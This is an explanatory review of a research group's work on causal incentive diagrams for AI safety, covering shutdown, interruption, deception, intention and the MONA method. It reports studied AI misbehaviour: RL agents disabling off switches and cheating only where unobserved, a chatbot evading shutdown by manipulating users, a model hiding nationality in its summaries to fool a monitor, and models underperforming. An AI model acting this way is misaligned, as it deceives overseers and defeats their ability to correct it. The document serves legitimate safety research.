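The theorem rests on two assumptions about the task. The first, that some change in the environment would alter the best policy, is hardly restrictive. The second is that the agent's decision does not affect any environmental variable on which utility depends. This covers classification and prediction, but excludes tasks in which an agent earns reward by changing the world. It therefore excludes every case where the agent could have an instrumental control incentive on an environmental variable, since that incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to utility. Richens and Everitt expect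 the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. They also assume that the utility function is known, so the theorem can provide a graph of the environment but not the agent's goal.

Carey raises two practical objections in his thesis. Real systems are not fully general and do not respond well to every change, so they do not always have a causal model of their environment. Even if they do, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or modify it. He suggests testing whether cutting-edge agents contain causal models, along the lines of existing work on chess and Othello. In the Othello experiment, which Richens and Everitt also cite, researchers found a representation of the board inside a GPT model that predicted legal moves. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match.

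### Recovering a model from behaviour

A second theorem can be used without access to the weights. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, including goals that take many steps. Here the agent's actions do affect the world.

To find the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, one gives the agent a choice between two bets on $n$ attempts. The agent wins the first bet if it reaches $s'$ at most $k$ times, and the second if it reaches $s'$ more than $k$ times. Its first move shows which bet it has chosen. If a good agent switches bets at about $k = 30$ when $n = 100$, the probability is about 0.3.

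Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ steps with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance of success. The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is then at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.075 when $n$ is 101 and 0.0075 when $n$ is 10,001. The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities.

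Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. This partly answers Carey's point about generality, at least in one small environment.

The original theorem covers only agents that see the full state and never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions and showed that competence at a smaller class of goals is enough. For agents that randomise, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

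These methods recover a table of what tends to follow each action, which is not quite the graph that the criteria need. If two variables change in the same time step, almost any such table is consistent with an arrow in either direction between them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. They also stress that the theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

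### What behaviour leaves open

Both theorems assume that an analyst can test the agent under many changes to its environment or with many goals. Often the analyst has only a record of what the agent did in one setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well such a record predicts what the agent will do in other settings. They assume that the agent acts on some internal causal model and is right about the effects of its decisions in the original setting.

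In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. It is then deployed to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models agree exactly with everything the system has seen, but they disagree about these new patients. Working through the example's equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

| Treatment | Original patients, either model | New patients, model A | New patients, model B |
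|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with model B will choose treatment 0. An observer cannot tell from the record which model the system has. The record does show that the advantage of treatment 1, according to the system's model, must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, but this range doesn't rule out either choice. In other cases an observer can exclude a decision, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. Excluding an unsafe decision in this way would provide a safety guarantee without knowledge of the causal graph.

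Wider questioning would settle the medical case, but not the counterfactuals that make incentives hard to measure. Suppose that half of all users click on post A when shown only that post, and half click on post B when shown only that one. Perhaps the same users would click on either post, or perhaps everyone who would click on A would ignore B. Every trial gives the same results in both cases, because nobody can show one user only A and only B at the same moment. Quantities that depend on this difference are called cross-world quantities, and Carey notes that the definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives both involve them. The 2024 theorem guarantees a model of what happens under interventions, which does not determine these quantities. An analyst who extracted that model perfectly could use its graph to rule out some incentives, but could not measure the rest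 from the model alone.

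## What later work did the group shape?

Carey's 2024 thesis briefly assesses how people had used the incentive concepts. Carey counts the theory as a success because it describes many safety problems in one language, but he calls its practical use a "partial success at this stage". He names two projects, both by members of the group, that had applied the concepts to machine-learning systems: the recommender with a path-specific objective and a test of intention in language models. The uses he lists from outside the group are mostly proposals.

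### Interruption

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studied a supervisor who sometimes overrides a learning agent's actions. If the overrides reduce the agent's reward, it might learn to disable its off switch, or to make its policy look harmless to whoever inspects it. Langlois and Everitt had both worked on the 2021 incentives paper, and they used that paper's concept of a response incentive to describe these two behaviours.

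The resulting behaviour depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the reward that will follow each action by assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action at every later step. The estimate therefore ignores overrides by a supervisor. A related method, Sarsa, can be adapted in two ways. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose next, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually taken, and so learns that being overridden reduces reward. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep the ones that collect the most reward.

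Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough exploration, converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. They then ran all four algorithms in three toy environments.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | When a supervisor simulates it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats everywhere and gets caught |
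| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats everywhere and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Avoids the real task and cheats in the simulation |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves in the simulation and cheats in the real task |

The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. An agent that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores this randomness, for the same reason. Designers can make the agent handle both correctly by choosing which interventions the algorithm treats as overrides and which as ordinary facts about the environment.

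In the last environment, cheating on the real task gives a reward of 3 and honest work gives 2. In the simulation, the rewards are 1 and 0. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy, and if the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is also the deceptive one. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they get less reward, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

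The incentive concepts played a fairly small part in this. The proofs work directly on the algorithms' update rules, and the diagrams classify the results. The experiments are convincing for small environments, but they do not show how a large language model trained by reinforcement learning would respond to being overridden.

### Shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what it would take for a shutdown instruction to protect the person who gives it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked it to shut down. They define three conditions:

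- *Obedience*: the system, along with any other agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks whenever, given what they can see, they should expect to do worse if the system continues than if it stops.
- *Caution*: the person can expect to be no worse off than some neutral level, set at zero, if the system shuts down.

Let $U$ be the person's utility and $U_{S=0}$ the utility they would get if the system shut down. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all the cases gives

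$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

where the last step is the caution condition. Without it, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant person would then have no reason to ask.

The guarantee concerns the person's overall expected utility, so it allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might rightly let it continue.

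They also use the definitions to compare earlier proposals. Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown instruction. But the agent also has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and may build other agents that will not stop. Causal indifference, a kind of path-specific objective, solves that problem but gives the agent no reason to keep the person properly informed. An agent trained by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may ignore instructions if it starts with mistaken beliefs about what the person wants.

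Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes the three conditions as constraints. They point out that vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the system to maximise it. Their result is more useful as a target for other methods, such as debate between AI advisers, than as a way to build a system.

The group also drew on outside ideas here. In 2020 Alex Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because these would not obstruct them if their goals changed. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve such non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this conjecture, showing that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction as long as the person's change of mind does not make them less vigilant.

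A year later, Carey thought the paper was too new to have had a demonstrated impact. A forum writer proposed a system that would respond to a shutdown button without trying to manipulate it. This closely resembled causal indifference, but the writer seems to have reached the idea independently, since a member of the group had to point out the resemblance.

The diagrams themselves had spread earlier. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues listed papers that had already used them to study whether people can redirect an agent, how ambitious it is and whether it tampers with its reward. Koen Holtman, who wrote one of these papers in 2020, is probably the clearest early example of an outside user. Michael Cohen and colleagues wrote another, but one of them, Marcus Hutter, had worked with Everitt on reward tampering.

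### Deception and intention

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and two colleagues at Imperial College London used causal models to define deception. Roughly, a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the system does not itself believe. Under this definition, a system does not deceive anyone if it passes on its own mistake or misleads by accident. The working group describes the paper's experiments, on reinforcement-learning agents and language models, as illustrations of the definition.

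That definition needs an account of intention. Other researchers had defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, because they thought intent was not clearly defined for such systems. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues, defines intention in a way that an experimenter can test from behaviour. The definition builds on SCIMs, and its graphical criterion has the same form as the one for instrumental control.

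The idea, which Carey's thesis traces to work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose an assistant can send a customer a reminder to pay an invoice. The payment is worth 10 to the assistant, the reminder costs 1, and the customer pays only if reminded. Sending the reminder earns 9 and doing nothing earns 0. If the customer were certain to pay anyway, doing nothing would earn 10 and the assistant would have no reason to send the reminder, so the payment counts as intended.

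The reminder may also annoy the customer. This annoyance is a side effect, because if the customer were going to be annoyed anyway, doing nothing would still earn 0 and the assistant would still send the reminder.

Researchers can test whether a language model intends an outcome by stating in the prompt that the outcome is guaranteed and checking whether the model's choice changes. The test requires no access to the weights, so it could be repeated on any current model. The results for models available in early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. If a model doesn't believe the guarantee, it may act as before, and an outcome it intended would then look like a side effect.

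Several people outside the group have proposed related uses. According to Carey, Carroll and colleagues (2023) and Ashton and Franklin (2022) proposed using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation, and Sharkey and colleagues (2024) proposed using incentive concepts in safety auditing. None of these lead authors was on the group's 2023 membership list. Borrowing a definition shows more influence than a citation does, but a proposed audit is weaker evidence than an audit that has produced findings. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits the group's models with making honesty, deception and manipulation precise enough to analyse.

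### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system pursues goals in general, which testing for one intention does not show. The score reflects how much better one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, more or less reliably, than by guessing at random. It is zero if the assumption does not help, and at most one bit for a single choice between two equally available options.

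Everitt and colleagues took a more practical approach in April 2025, with language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested each model on subtasks to measure its abilities, estimated how well it would perform on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than estimated, and prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. Those models are now more than a year and a half old, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the scores. The method also has little to do with the graphical criteria, because it uses performance on the larger task, rather than a causal graph, to judge whether a model uses its abilities.

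### Google DeepMind

Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey, lists the working group among the company's safety teams. This is a little misleading, because only Everitt and Jon Richens worked there, out of thirteen members named in the 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues.

Google DeepMind's main team for existential risk described its work in August 2024, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. It called the causal work a "long-running stream of research", much of it done with members of the group outside the company. The team's three "big bets" were better human oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. One team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. The causal work was therefore a recognised but secondary part of a fairly small team's research. The team said the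 causal work still informed methods for managing an agent's incentives, such as those based on process supervision, which rewards the steps an AI system takes as well as the result.

Five months later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) presented a method of this kind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make cheating easier later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

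The paper uses CIDs to explain why this should work. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through later states to later rewards, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all of those states and rewards. In the diagram for MONA, later rewards don't count towards the objective for the current action, so the agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later ones. Farquhar and colleagues call the proof "straightforward given the CID". They note that the 2021 recommender can be seen as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

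One of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

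With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions.

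The method failed when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The failure is easy to understand from a causal diagram, in which the new approval signal restores a path from the summary, through the later decision, to the reward.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. Removing an incentive from training also does not guarantee that the model will behave well. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, since the goal a model learns can differ from its training objective. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance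 and simpler monitoring was probably enough.

This is the best evidence that the group's ideas have reached practical work on language models. Only one of the seven authors, Sebastian Farquhar, also appears on the group's list of papers. The paper uses one of the group's definitions in a theorem about a method, and then tests the method. But the experiments do not depend on the theorem, and the paper also credits an older proposal with a similar aim, Christiano's approval-directed agents.

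In April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) presented MONA as part of its approach to safety, under the heading of systems that are easier to understand. The accompanying paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), lists Everitt and Farquhar among its core contributors. The paper proposes better oversight and training as the main defences against misaligned systems, backed up by monitoring and limits on access. It includes "safer design patterns" among several techniques that can strengthen these defences.

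### Work in 2026

Members have continued to use CIDs for new problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Everitt and Richens co-authored, uses them to study how developers can train an AI system to report what it knows about things they cannot check. Christiano and colleagues had posed this question informally.

Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same reports, so they can check its answers about those measurements. But they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot depend directly on the truth about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective.

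Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system. When every judgement the developers make during training is correct, a system that gives whatever answer they would judge to be true earns the same full reward as an honest one. The two may give different answers later, on questions where the developers would be wrong. A solution would have to distinguish between equally capable systems by something other than their behaviour, perhaps their internal workings.

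In this result, the CID helps to prove that the training objective does not determine the learned behaviour. CIDs did not have this role in the 2021 criteria.

Papers further from the group's own work can cite it while borrowing much less. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a November paper on long-lived personal assistants, calls the group's analysis "descriptive" because it works out what incentives an existing system has. The paper itself aims to install an incentive mechanism in a running assistant and measure whether it changes behaviour. It cites the group's criteria as background but does not use them for this.

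Some members have also moved into other safety projects. Ward and Damiano Fornasiere, who were at Imperial and the University of Barcelona in 2023, are listed under LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit AI safety organisation, in the July 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Another member, David Hyland of Oxford, is a co-author. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that predicts the consequences of actions but has no stake in them, because its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper extends standard causal concepts to define this aim, which is close to that of the counterfactual oracle. However, Bengio and colleagues credit the idea of disconnecting a predictor from its own effects to a 2017 paper by Babcock and colleagues on containing AI systems.
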